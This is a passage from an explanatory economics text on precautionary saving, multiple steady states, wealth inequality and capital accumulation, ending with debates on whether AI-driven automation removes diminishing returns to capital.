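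### Why one rental rate is close to α×δ

When both r and the disaster income are low enough, households consume almost nothing. Nearly all output then goes into replacing worn-out capital, so δK is almost equal to Y, and K/Y is about 1/δ. The rental rate firms pay, α divided by K/Y, is therefore about α×δ. In Walsh's example this is 0.30 × 0.90, or 27%.

Since α is below 1, α×δ is always below δ, so the net return is negative. With Aiyagari's α = 0.36 and δ = 0.08, the formula gives a rental rate of 2.88% and an r of −5.12%. Capital would be worth 12.5 years of output, compared with 2.96 under full insurance. The economy would have about 9.5 times as much capital but only 2.25 times as much output, and nearly all of that output would go to replacing capital.

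These values only illustrate the formula, since Walsh's proof of three steady states uses different ones. But he also proves that a steady state near α×δ exists whenever

(β(1−π))^(1/(γ−1)) > 1 − (1−α)δ

and the disaster income is close enough to zero, where π is the yearly chance of leaving the disaster. With Aiyagari's α, β and δ and γ = 3, this holds if π is below about 6%, which means that disasters last more than 16 years on average. The economy may then have no other steady state. So the low-return outcome does not in itself require an extreme β or δ, although it does require people to face many years with almost no income and no help.

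Households in this steady state save nearly everything they can, even though the return is low. Depreciation keeps total wealth finite, because an economy cannot maintain more capital than its whole output can replace.

Walsh's β and δ are less strange if each period lasts about 31 years, because they then correspond to a ρ of 4% a year and depreciation of about 7% a year. But the disaster would last 31,000 years on average, so the example is still a proof of possibility and not a description of any real economy.

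### How often several steady states appear

Walsh and Young searched for less extreme examples by drawing 24,000 random parameter sets. They allowed γ up to 8, any depreciation rate, and a capital share between 0.2 and 0.5. In about half the sets, they replaced the lowest income with a disaster income of 10⁻⁶.

After dropping 327 parameter sets with possible numerical problems, they found three steady states in 250 of the remaining 23,673 and one in all the others. All 250 had the disaster income, and these were about 2% of the sets that had it. None had γ below 1.49, depreciation below 19% a year, or income persistence below 0.47. Lower β and less volatile income also made multiple steady states more likely, while the capital share made no clear difference. In half of the 250 cases, the lowest rental rate was within 2% of α×δ.

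Depreciation and persistence both matter because persistent disasters are long and depreciation makes saving for them expensive. Aiyagari's depreciation rate of 8% is well below the lowest rate at which Walsh and Young found several steady states. The 2% does not measure how likely a real economy is to have several steady states, since the parameters came from wide ranges and not from data. A search also cannot rule out such cases outside the limits it found.

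The example that Walsh and Young study most closely has γ = 2.39, β = 0.97, income persistence of 0.86 and depreciation of 42%. The parameters are fairly ordinary apart from depreciation and the disaster income. The rental rates in the three steady states are about 32%, 17% and 13%, all below the depreciation rate, so r is negative in each. The steady state with the lowest rate has about 3.6 times as much capital as the one with the highest, but about a tenth of the average consumption.

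### How expectations and history choose the total

In this example, Walsh and Young find that the economy can move from any of the three steady states to any other just because households expect it to, with no change in preferences, income risk or technology. Suppose it starts in the steady state with the highest rate, and everyone starts to expect lower returns. Households then save more to protect themselves against disaster. Capital grows, returns fall as expected, and the economy settles in a new steady state after about 20 years.

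A move to a lower interest rate makes almost everyone worse off, because they depend on their savings and now earn less on them. Only people in the disaster with almost no wealth gain, because their wages will be higher when they work again. Wealth is more equally distributed at the lower rate.

In this example, all three equilibria remained when small shocks hit the productivity of the whole economy, and interest rates stayed in three separate ranges. Walsh and Young had suspected that such shocks would leave only one equilibrium. They speculate that a central bank could set off a move to lower rates by convincing people that returns will stay low, though they acknowledge that 42% depreciation is too high for the example to explain actual interest rates.

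Past events can also determine which steady state the economy reaches. In a more extreme example, with β = 0.1, γ = 6.5, α = 0.5 and full depreciation, the rental rates in the three steady states are about 50%, 62% and 225%. Walsh and Young start the economy at 62%, raise productivity by 0.8% for a single year, and assume that households always expect the latest rental rate to last forever. The slightly higher output leads to more saving, which lowers the return, and the lower return leads cautious households to save even more. The economy eventually settles at 50%, with about one and a half times as much capital as before the shock.

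## Savers who differ in patience, motive or luck with investments

Almost all the households described so far are equally patient, want wealth only for what it will buy, and earn the same safe return. Dropping any of these assumptions can change the distribution of wealth much more than the total. A falling return may keep total wealth finite without limiting how large any one household's fortune can grow. Even if every fortune is limited, a few households may own almost all the wealth.

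### The most patient savers end up with the capital

Suppose there is no risk, and some households have a rate of time preference ρ of 2% and the rest 4%. At an interest rate of 3%, the first group saves and the second spends its wealth. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, describe how the most patient households end up owning everything, with the interest rate r settling at the lowest ρ in the population, which is 2% here. A household adds to its wealth whenever βR is above 1, so total wealth can stay constant only if βR equals 1 for the most patient households. βR is then below 1 for everyone else, so they spend their wealth until they have none.

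Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1928, and economists call it Ramsey's conjecture. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) states it as the claim that, in a stationary equilibrium, the most patient own all the capital and the others live on their wages. In 1980, Robert Becker analysed the case in which households cannot borrow. Later papers, starting with one by Becker and Ciprian Foias in 1987, showed that impatient households in that economy do not always run out of wealth within a finite time.

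The number of patient households does not affect r. At an interest rate of 2%, firms in Aiyagari's economy want capital worth 3.6 years of output. If only one household in 100 has a ρ of 2%, each of these households owns 360 times the yearly output per household, and the other 99% own nothing.

If earnings are risky, r has to be below 2%, because the supply of assets now grows without limit as r rises toward the lowest ρ in the population, even if very few households are that patient. Impatient households now hold some wealth as protection, so ownership is slightly less concentrated. Each household's wealth is still bounded if earnings are, because βR is below 1 for every group.

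All this assumes that savers are price-takers. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences*, agents respond strategically to one another and their patience can change, and all of them end up owning some capital. A simpler case with constant patience shows why strategic behaviour has this effect. Suppose two large savers own all the capital and hire workers who own none. Each knows that its own saving lowers the return on everything it already has. A saver who owns a share s of the capital then stops saving when

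ρ = (r + δ)(1 − (1−α)s) − δ

If one saver has a ρ of 2% and the other 4%, the interest rate settles at about 8.2%. The more patient saver owns 60% of the capital and the less patient one 40%. Capital is worth 2.2 years of output, compared with 3.6 if both were price-takers.

### How much capital extreme patience can add

With Aiyagari's production function, firms' demand for capital is proportional to (r+δ)^(−1/(1−α)). The table uses α = 0.36 and δ = 8% and compares each case with the economy in which r is 4%. In every row except the last, there is no risk and r equals the ρ of the most patient households.

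| Case | r | Capital (years of output) | Capital | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 4% | 4% | 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ρ = 2% | 2% | 3.6 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| ρ = 1% | 1% | 4.0 | 1.57 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| ρ = 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.4 | 1.85 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| ρ close to zero | 0% | 4.5 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.06 |
| Households reinvest all output | −5.1% | 12.5 | 9.30 | 2.23 | 0 |

Most of the increase in capital comes from the first few percentage points cut from ρ. Lowering ρ from 4% to 1% raises capital by 57%, but lowering it from 0.1% almost to zero adds only about 2%. Even households that care about the distant future almost as much as about today hold only 1.9 times as much capital as households with a ρ of 4%. They stop adding capital at that level because another machine would produce only enough to cover its own wear.

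To accumulate more capital, households would have to accept a loss on their savings, as very frightened households do in some of the economies described earlier. Even they cannot go past the last row, where nobody consumes anything. This limit, about 9.3 times the capital at r = 4%, does not depend on preferences, but it rises with more workers or better technology. It exists only because each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, an assumption the next section drops.

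### Small differences in patience and large differences in wealth

In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith showed that small differences in patience can greatly concentrate wealth. In their main version, all households are equally patient and differ only in their luck with employment. The richest 1% own 3% of the wealth, and the Gini index is 0.25. They then let the discount rate ρ vary slightly between households. At any time, 80% of households have a ρ of about 4.4% a year, 10% have 2.8% and 10% have 5.9%. Each household's patience changes at random, and a spell at either extreme lasts 50 years on average, roughly as long as one generation heads a family.

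With these differences in patience, the richest 1% in Krusell and Smith's model own 24% of the wealth and the Gini index is 0.82, compared with 30% and 0.79 in the American data they used. The result shows that differences of one or two percentage points would be enough to bring the model close to the data. It is not evidence that people really differ this much, because Krusell and Smith chose the spread in patience to get a close match.

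Patience is temporary in their economy, so r can be above the lowest ρ without making total wealth infinite. A patient household's wealth may grow for decades, until the family becomes less patient and starts to spend it. Death can have the same effect. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, heirs inherit wealth but not patience, and people do not plan for what happens after they die. If the chance of dying is 2% a year and r is 4%, only people with a ρ below about 1.9% accumulate wealth. The least patient spend everything they inherit and then live on their wages.

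Andolfatto and Redekop computed that when everyone becomes more patient, wages, wealth and well-being rise and the return on capital falls. They could not prove that this always happens, and for technical reasons they capped how much capital one person can own.

John Stachurski and Alexis Akira Toda leave out that limit in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*. In one example, people earn a constant income, differ in patience, and die at random. Instead of leaving bequests, they hold annuities, which pay a higher return while they live and nothing afterwards. In equilibrium, βR is above 1 for at least one group, and people in that group get richer every year until they die.

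Suppose that γ = 2, the chance of dying is 2% a year, and βR = 1.02, so that r is about two points above ρ. Wealth then grows by (βR)^(1/γ) − 1, or about 1%, a year. It doubles in 70 years, and 24% of people live that much longer. A fortune twice as large is therefore about a quarter as common, at any size. Economists call this a Pareto distribution. The share of people with more than x is proportional to x^(−ζ), where ζ, the Pareto exponent, is here

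ζ = −γ ln(1−p)/ln(βR) ≈ 2

and p is the yearly chance of dying. A lower exponent means that very large fortunes are more common. If the exponent were 1 or less, average wealth would be infinite, but Stachurski and Toda prove that it is always above 1 in equilibrium. Total wealth is therefore finite, although no single fortune has a ceiling. If everyone in their example is equally patient, r equals ρ and all fortunes are the same size.

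### Savers who value wealth for itself

If all households are equally patient and the return is safe, the very rich spend more than they earn. With r = 3%, ρ = 4% and γ = 2, they spend about 117% of their income. Real rich households seem to spend less than they earn. Ma, Song and Toda (2026), in *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics*, cite an estimate that the richest 1% in the United States saved about 43% of their disposable income in the 1980s and have since raised this to more than 54%.

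One explanation is that people value wealth itself, and not only what it will buy. Economists have studied such preferences since at least 1968, when Mordecai Kurz put wealth into the utility function. Let v(w) be the well-being that a household gets each year from owning wealth w. Saving one more unit now brings R units of extra consumption next year, as before, and also the pleasure of owning those R units at the start of that year. Without uncertainty, the Euler equation becomes

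u′(cₜ) = βR[u′(cₜ₊₁) + v′(wₜ₊₁)]

If consumption and wealth stay constant, this gives the return that the household needs in order to keep its wealth:

1 + r = (1+ρ)/(1 + v′(w)/u′(c))

The required return is below ρ because the household values wealth for its own sake. This return keeps falling as the household gets richer if extra wealth loses its appeal more slowly than extra consumption. Suppose v(w) = ψw^(1−η)/(1−η), where ψ is the strength of the taste for wealth and η measures how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal, as γ does for consumption. If η is below γ, a very rich household is almost indifferent to more consumption but still enjoys more wealth.

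A household with wages of 1 a year, ρ = 4%, γ = 2, η = 1 and ψ = 0.01 needs a return of 3.8% to keep its wealth constant if it has savings of 100, 3.0% if it has 1,000, and 1.6% if it has 10,000. At an interest rate of 3%, a household with savings of more than about 1,000 therefore keeps getting richer, while one with savings of 500 gradually spends most of them. The wealth gap between two households with the same preferences can thus keep growing because one started with more.

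Ma and Toda (2025), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, prove that the comparison between η and γ determines how the very rich behave, even when income and returns are risky:

- If η is below γ, consumption grows only in proportion to w^(η/γ), so the share of wealth that households spend falls towards zero. With η = 1 and γ = 2, a household with 100 times as much wealth consumes about 10 times as much.
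- If η equals γ, the very rich spend a fixed share of their wealth, but a smaller one than they would without the taste for wealth.
- If η is above γ, the taste for wealth stops affecting the share that the very rich spend, however large ψ is.

They illustrate the first case with a household that lives for two periods. With the numbers above, its consumption in the first period approaches about 10 times the square root of its wealth. A household with 10,000 spends about a tenth of it, and one with a million spends about a hundredth.

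The same mathematics describes people who may die in any year and enjoy leaving wealth to their heirs. In a version that Ma and Toda calibrated to data, adding a taste for wealth lowered the Pareto exponent of wealth from 2.9 to 1.4, though the richest 1% still owned less than they do in reality. Saving rates also rose steeply with wealth, whereas without this taste they were sharply negative among the richest.

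A taste for wealth can remove the ceiling on individual fortunes, but it can't make total capital infinite while returns to capital diminish. If all households have this taste, their saving may push r below ρ and even below zero. But if they reinvested nearly all output, they would consume almost nothing, and they would then value a little more consumption above a little more wealth. They therefore stop before capital reaches its limit, which is 9.3 times its level at r = 4%. Households that cared only about wealth could reach that limit but not exceed it.

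### Why luck with earnings cannot explain the largest fortunes

The basic model can produce a very unequal distribution of wealth if earnings are unequal enough, as in one economy studied by Dávila and colleagues. But it cannot give wealth a thicker upper tail than income. Data from several countries show a thicker tail for wealth, with a Pareto exponent of about 1.5, compared with 2 to 3 for income. At the top, a fortune ten times as large is therefore about 30 times rarer, while an income ten times as large is 100 to 1,000 times rarer.

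Stachurski and Toda prove that no version of the basic model can reproduce this pattern if households live forever, have constant patience and earn a safe return, because rich households run down their wealth when r is below ρ. With r = 3%, ρ = 4% and γ = 2, a very rich household keeps about (βR)^(1/γ), or 99.5%, of its wealth from one year to the next, apart from new income. At that rate, about half of any windfall is gone after 144 years. A very large fortune can therefore come only from very large earnings that the household hasn't yet had time to spend.

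The proof relies on a lower limit on how much rich households consume. Stachurski and Toda replaced the original argument for that limit in a 2020 correction. The theorem does not show which of its conditions fails in reality. Death, risky returns and changes in patience can each produce a Pareto distribution of wealth even if income does not follow one. Toda has shown that random changes in patience can do so even without income risk, but the Pareto exponent is very sensitive to the exact parameter values.

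### Luck with investments

When returns are risky, luck multiplies wealth instead of adding to it. Suppose that each year a household's wealth after spending is either 1.2 or 0.75 times what it was before, with equal probability, and that the household then receives an income of 1. Wealth shrinks by 2.5% on average before the income arrives, so average wealth settles at 1/0.025, or 40.

If wealth shrank by exactly 2.5% every year, every household would end up with 40. With risky returns, one household in 1,024 has ten good years in a row, which multiplies its wealth by about six before counting new income. Such runs can be any length, so wealth has no upper limit.

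We can also work out how rare the largest fortunes are. Income hardly matters to them, so the households with more than x this year are those that had more than x/1.2 last year and a good return, or more than x/0.75 and a bad one. For a Pareto distribution, this requires

½(1.2^ζ + 0.75^ζ) = 1

which gives an exponent ζ of about 2. More volatile returns would lower it. Jess Benhabib, Alberto Bisin and Shenghao Zhu proved in 2015 that a Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari economy with investment risk can have a Pareto distribution of wealth of this kind. In their economy, households choose their own spending, γ is constant, and luck with earnings is independent of luck with investments.

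### When investment risk reduces total capital

Investment risk can also change the total. Like earnings risk, it gives households a reason to save more, but it also gives them a reason to avoid capital.

In *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Investment Risk and Aggregate Saving*, Angeletos (2006) studies households that each own a private business. They can lend to one another safely, but they cannot share the risk of their businesses. Private businesses account for almost half of the capital in the United States, and owners often have much of their wealth in them.

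The safe interest rate is again below ρ, but households invest in their businesses only if they expect to earn more than the safe rate. The return on capital can therefore be above ρ, and when it is, there is less capital than with full insurance.

Whether the total rises or falls depends on how households respond when extra risk makes investment less attractive. They may save less because saving is less rewarding, or save more because they are effectively poorer and want to protect their future consumption. The first response is stronger if they readily shift consumption between years when returns change. Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which equals 1/γ in the standard model. Angeletos allows it to differ from 1/γ.

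His condition is that investment risk lowers total capital if this elasticity is above approximately

x/(2−x)

where x is the share of the owners' wealth that is in their private businesses, counting the present value of future wages as part of their wealth. Wages matter because they cushion the owners against bad luck. If the businesses were their only wealth, x would be 1 and the elasticity would have to exceed 1. If x is about a third, it only has to exceed 0.2. Estimates of the elasticity vary a lot, but many of those for people with substantial assets are around 1.

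In a related model, Francisco Covas often found the opposite, with more capital than under full insurance. His households had no wages and no safe asset, so x was 1, and their elasticity was only about a half. Angeletos gives this as the main reason for the difference.

In his main example, Angeletos takes α, β and δ from Aiyagari and sets γ to 3 and the elasticity to 1. The standard deviation of business returns is 20%, and people who own nothing account for about half of consumption. The table compares this example with two others.

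| | Safe interest rate | Expected return on capital | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 20% | 3.4% | 6.4% | −9% |
| Standard deviation of 40% | 2.8% | 10.7% | −22% |

Capital falls by 24% in the main example. Even with an elasticity of a third, the saving rate falls by 2.6 percentage points, whereas a comparable amount of earnings risk raised it by only about 0.24 points in Aiyagari's economy. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody has measured the risk of private businesses precisely. Angeletos considers a standard deviation of 20% cautious, since the figure for the return on a single publicly traded stock is about 50%.

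Adding a second sector of safe, publicly owned companies reduces the fall in capital to 16%, but output still falls by 8%. Households move capital and workers from private businesses to the public companies, which are less productive.

Total capital reaches a steady level in Angeletos's economy, but the distribution of wealth keeps widening. Households with twice as much wealth save and invest twice as much, so the gap between rich and poor has no tendency to close. If business owners have a third of their wealth in their businesses, their wealth varies by about 6.6% a year. If they all started with equal wealth, the richest 1% of them would own about 5% of the owners' wealth after 100 years and about 40% after 1,000. Angeletos suggests that replacing a small random group of households each year with new ones of average wealth would stop the widening without changing the totals much.

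### When the rich save nearly all their income

Risky returns may also explain why the rich save so much, even if they value wealth only for what it will buy. In their earlier work on the saving rate of the rich, Ma and Toda asked when the share of wealth that households spend falls to zero as they get richer. If returns are independent from year to year, this happens when

E[βR^(1−γ)] ≥ 1

while E[βR] is still below 1. With a safe return, both conditions can hold only if r is negative. With risky returns and γ above 1, R^(1−γ) gives extra weight to bad years, so enough risk can satisfy the first condition even when the average return is positive. If γ is 1 or less, no amount of risk is enough.

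The required risk depends strongly on γ. If returns are lognormal with a mean of about 3% and ρ is about 4%, the standard deviation of returns has to be at least 26% for γ = 2, 18% for γ = 3, and 13% for γ = 5. Very rich households depend almost entirely on their investments, so a bad return would cut their future consumption nearly in proportion. If they are risk-averse enough, they protect themselves by spending an ever smaller share of what they have.

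Using American data on returns and on the portfolios of the richest 0.01%, Ma and Toda found that this happens when γ is above roughly 4 to 5. They also estimated that a γ of about 6.4 would explain the mix of assets the rich hold. Other economists doubt that the conditions are realistic, and in later work on wealth preferences, Ma and Toda cite that criticism as a reason to look for another explanation.

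Ma, Song and Toda find a weaker condition, that a household may become less risk-averse in the future. Suppose γ is 3 today but has a 1% chance of being 2 next year. At consumption of 1,000, marginal utility is 1,000 times higher with γ = 2 than with γ = 3. The 1% chance therefore multiplies the expected value of an extra unit of consumption next year by about 11. The multiple grows with consumption, so the richest households save almost everything, whatever the risk to their income or investments.

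This result depends on the strong assumption that when a lower γ makes a person less risk-averse, it also makes them value very high consumption far more. Real people may become more willing to gamble without valuing luxury a thousand times more.

Both results describe a single household that takes returns as given. If the average return is positive and the richest households spend almost none of their wealth, their wealth grows on average every year. An economy of households that live forever cannot reach a stationary equilibrium with finite total wealth while this continues. Either something breaks up the largest fortunes, such as division among heirs at death, or the growing supply of capital pushes returns down until the rich stop accumulating.

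## Production in which returns to capital stop falling

Every limit on total capital so far, including the ceiling of about 9.3 times its level at r = 4%, depends on diminishing returns. If returns to capital stop falling, that ceiling disappears and total wealth may grow forever.

Capital accumulation ends if the marginal product of capital eventually falls below the depreciation rate, δ, plus the net return that savers require.

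Without risk, savers with ordinary preferences require a net return of ρ. If δ = 8% and ρ = 4%, machinery that costs 100 has to add at least 12 to yearly output, 8 to replace what wears out and 4 to compensate the owner for waiting. If the marginal product of capital is 15% today but would be 11% with ten times as much capital, growth stops when the marginal product has fallen to 12%. Growth never stops if the marginal product stays at 13% however much capital there is.

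### A floor under the return

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, ε, appears in a common production function:

Y = A[aK^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−a)L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here A is the level of technology and a is the weight on capital. Aiyagari's production function is the case where ε = 1. If ε is 1 or less, production requires labour, and the marginal product of capital falls towards zero as capital grows, so it eventually falls below any hurdle. If ε is above 1, the marginal product never falls below A·a^(ε/(ε−1)).

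Take A = 1, a = 0.36 and ε = 2. Multiplying out the formula gives approximately

Y = 0.13K + 0.46√(KL) + 0.41L

Machines alone would produce 0.13K, workers alone would produce 0.41L, and the middle term is what they add by working together. One more unit of capital adds 0.13 + 0.23√(L/K) to output. As capital per worker grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, leaving a floor on returns of about 13% (12.96% before rounding).

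That is above the hurdle of 12%, so growth continues forever, though slowly. The interest rate r approaches 4.96%, and with γ = 2 consumption eventually grows by about 0.5% a year. If δ is 20%, the hurdle is 24% and growth stops. The table shows where it stops for several values of δ, with ρ = 4% throughout. These numbers are illustrative.

| δ | Hurdle | Final capital (top row = 1) | Capital in years of output | Capital's share of output | Wage (top row = 1) |
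|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 1 | 2.3 | 54% | 1 |
| 12% | 16% | 13 | 5.1 | 81% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 14% | 113 | 6.6 | 93% | 6.2 |
| 9% | 13% | 76,000 | 7.7 | 99.7% | 150 |
| 8% | 12% | no limit | approaches 7.7 | approaches 100% | no limit |

The first four rows have a limit, but in the fourth it is so distant that it would hardly matter to anyone alive today. Wages rise in every row because workers have more and more machines to work with, even as their share of output shrinks.

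Precautionary saving also raises capital much more when returns barely fall as capital grows. Suppose δ = 10% and uninsured income risk pushes r from 4% down to 3.5%. With Aiyagari's production function, capital rises by about 6%. With ε = 2, it rises to 3.7 times its previous level. Precautionary saving alone still can't make capital grow forever if the floor is below δ + ρ, because the precautionary motive weakens as households get richer relative to their earnings.

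### Machines that do workers' jobs

In the past, adding machines eventually left too few people to use them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare the extra machines to a third hammer, which is of little use to someone with two hands. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But those estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work.

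Machines that can do a worker's job can stop the return to capital from falling, even if the elasticity of substitution ε between equipment and labour is no higher than before. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), firms divide their capital between ordinary equipment and AI that performs workers' tasks. While capital is scarce, firms buy only equipment, and its return falls as each worker gets more of it. Eventually, a unit of AI adds as much to output as another unit of equipment.

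From then on, firms add equipment and AI in fixed proportions. If α is one third, a third of each addition to capital is equipment and two thirds is AI. Equipment per worker, counting human and artificial workers, stays constant, so the return on capital stops falling. The wage also stays constant, because each person has as much equipment as before and competes with AI that does the same work.

*Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share* (2021) derives a falling labour share from capital accumulation alone, with few restrictions on how easily capital replaces labour (ε). But automating every task in the long run does not guarantee that capital owners receive all income. Bond and Kremens (2024) derive a separate condition for that outcome in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*.

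Scarce land or energy can bring diminishing returns back. Even if robots can build more robots, they still need space, power and materials. If the owners of these resources always receive 5% of output and labour no longer matters, the return on capital falls by about 3.4% of its value each time capital doubles. If capital grows without limit, the return eventually falls below any positive hurdle rate.

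How much capital grows before it stops depends heavily on the starting return. With a hurdle of 12%, capital grows less than fivefold if the return starts at 12.96%, but can grow about a millionfold if it starts at 24%.

The 5% figure is Trammell and Patel's estimate of the share of world income that natural resources receive today. They expect this share to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, though perhaps not for a long time. If the share rises in the meantime, the return falls faster than in this calculation.

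### Would full automation remove the limit?

In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel reassess the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital accumulation lowered returns and raised wages. They expect this self-correction to stop once machines can produce good substitutes for everything people produce.

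One of their reasons for thinking it worked in the past is that growth in the richest economies has been fairly steady for centuries. If capital could already grow without labour, each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently. In the example with a hurdle of 12%, a 10% increase in A raises the floor to about 14.3% and long-run growth from 0.5% to 1.1% a year. A series of such improvements would have made growth accelerate.

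A constant return also changes what happens when some savers are more patient than others. Under diminishing returns, the patient push r down until everyone else spends their wealth. If r instead stays at 4.96%, a household with ρ = 4% gets richer by about 0.5% a year and one with ρ = 2% by about 1.5%, so the ratio between their fortunes doubles roughly every 70 years. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to widen in this way and call for a global, highly progressive tax on capital.

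The economist Brian Albrecht replied in January 2026 with *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026). He accepts that AI may make substitution easy and raise capital's share of income. But he argues that the share may settle at 60% or 80%, and that Trammell and Patel skip this possibility. For labour's share to reach zero while people still earn something, capital has to grow without limit, so its return has to stay above the hurdle at every level of capital.

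Albrecht doubts that it would, because fast progress also makes machines obsolete. A chip that still works perfectly may lose much of its value when a better one appears. He considers a yearly loss of 30% plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. If savers require a 3% return, the hurdle is then 33%. Trammell and Patel cite the same 30% for graphics processors, but use it to argue that investors could move capital quickly from one country to another.

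Albrecht is right that easy substitution does not imply unlimited growth, since capital stops growing in the economies in the first four rows of the table, which all have ε = 2. He is less convincing when he writes that perfect substitution between capital and labour would make labour worthless, and so take its share of income to zero, however much capital there was. In Caballero's model, AI substitutes perfectly for people in their tasks, but their wage does not fall, and their share of income shrinks only as the amount of AI grows.

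The 33% hurdle also includes the loss from obsolescence but not the gain. Old machines lose value because new ones are better or cheaper, and those new machines let the same savings buy more productive capacity. Suppose a machine costs 100, adds 13 a year to output, and loses 5% a year to wear. The price of an equivalent new machine falls by 20% a year, and savers require 4%. The hurdle is then 29% of the price, and at 100 the machine returns only 13%, so nobody buys it. After four years a new one costs 41 and still adds 13 a year, or about 32% of its price, which is above the hurdle.

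If prices stop falling, so does the loss from obsolescence, and the hurdle drops to 9%. Obsolescence can therefore delay investment but is unlikely to stop accumulation forever. Albrecht mentions that cheaper machines would lower the hurdle, but he leaves this effect out of his 33% figure. Rapid physical wear, or scarce power and space that force owners to scrap old machines, would be a stronger obstacle.

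Even rapid depreciation may not stop growth if production itself improves technology. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), *Data-Driven Automation*, firms collect data as they produce, and the data, which do not wear out, make machines more productive and let them take over more tasks. When households can also accumulate capital, growth accelerates so much that output becomes infinite in finite time, even if capital depreciates quickly and tasks are strong complements. No real economy could do this, so something the model omits, such as limited energy, would have to prevent it.

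Trammell and Patel added several notes to their essay in early January 2026, but none addresses the point about obsolescence. In one, they clarify that "full automation" means capital is abundant and every good, or a close substitute, can be made without labour. People might still work, and their wages might be very high. In another, they allow that a steady supply of new goods that at first require labour might slow or even block capital-driven growth, though Trammell thinks a permanent block is unlikely.

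Albrecht also objects to the tax. If the government takes 20% of savers' net return, those who require 4% after tax need 5% before it. With δ = 8%, the hurdle rises from 12% to 13%, so capital stops growing at the enormous level in the fourth row of the table instead of growing without limit. Wages stop growing too, so workers eventually lose from the tax unless they receive enough of the revenue. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the tax would slow growth but consider it worthwhile for limiting inequality. They point out in a note that a flat consumption tax would not discourage saving, though it would not stop capital ownership from becoming concentrated.

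Albrecht later said he had responded to "one tiny part" of the essay. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this remark and agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises. But he doubts the premises, especially that humans would keep owning most of the capital.

### When savers come to require a higher return

The analysis so far has assumed that the return savers require stays the same as capital grows. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) study an economy in which savers as a group hold more wealth only if they earn a higher return. Each household faces a constant risk of losing all its savings and having to live on its wages. Households that avoid this for a long time become very rich.

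Suppose the yearly chance of losing everything is p, and ρ already takes account of this risk. A household's resources, including the value of its future wages, grow by about (r − ρ)/γ a year until it loses its savings. Total wealth is constant when the growth of surviving fortunes offsets the losses, which requires

r = ρ + γps

where s is capital's share of income after depreciation. With ρ = 4%, γ = 2 and p = 2%, r has to be 5% if s is a quarter and 6% if it is a half. Automation that raises capital's share therefore raises the return on wealth permanently.

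A higher return lets surviving fortunes grow faster, so wealth becomes more concentrated. In this simple version, the Pareto exponent of wealth is 1/s, which falls from 4 to 2 as s rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Wages may stagnate because owners of capital keep part of the gain from automation. If savers supplied any amount of capital at r = ρ, the return would go back to ρ in the long run and workers would receive that gain instead.

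The required return rises to at most ρ + γp, or 8% here. With δ at 8%, accumulation therefore continues forever only if the floor is above 16%, up from 12%. In the earlier example, where the floor is 13%, capital now stops growing when r is about 7% and capital is worth about 5.8 years of output.

### When savers come to accept a lower return

In Caballero's model, only capital owners save, and they value wealth for itself, so they accept a lower return as they get richer. Their well-being each year is ln c + θW, where W is their wealth and θ measures how strongly they value it. In a steady state, the interest rate they require is ρ/(1 + θW).

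If owners have no taste for wealth, the payout they require from capital is constant and there is normally one steady state. If they have a taste for wealth, the required payout falls as capital grows. In Caballero's illustrative example, capital pays 8.90% a year throughout the range in which firms are adding AI. The required payout falls from 9.04% at the start of this range to 8.68% at the end, so capital becomes worth adding partway through.

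The range ends because the model limits the amount of AI that firms can use. Caballero attributes this limit to scarce data, power and infrastructure, or to how quickly organisations can adapt. Once firms reach the limit, extra capital goes only into ordinary equipment and returns fall again. The economy therefore has a steady state with little capital, another with a lot, and an unstable one between them. Capital above the unstable level can sustain itself, while capital below it shrinks back if investors value it correctly.

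With Caballero's numbers, the high-capital state has 33% more capital and 11% more output than the low one. The interest rate is 2.6% instead of 3.0%. Workers' share of output falls from about 67% to 62%, but their wages are 3.5% higher. Accumulation continues as the interest rate falls, because the return that owners require also falls, until scarce AI capacity eventually stops it.

An economy that starts in the low state does not reach the high state if investors value capital correctly, but it can if they overestimate returns for long enough. In the example, they initially overestimate returns by 5 percentage points. If evidence takes 20 years to halve this error, investment carries the economy past the unstable level, and the capital remains after the error has faded. If the error halves within a year, investment falls too soon and the economy returns to the low state.

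Interest rates rise while the boom lasts, because firms compete for funds to invest. Wages never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails, since capital never falls below its original amount. Capital owners bear the risk, because they cut their consumption to invest at prices that later fall.

Caballero chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data. The existence of the high state also depends on a taste for wealth that does not weaken as the owner gets richer, so each extra unit adds the same θ to well-being.

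### When automation pays for itself

If automation cuts wages, it also cuts workers' saving, some of which may be funding the automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without that saving. They distinguish ordinary capital from artificial labour, which does the work of people but can be accumulated by its owners like machines. "Breakaway" occurs when saving from the income on these two assets is enough to replace what wears out and automate more tasks.

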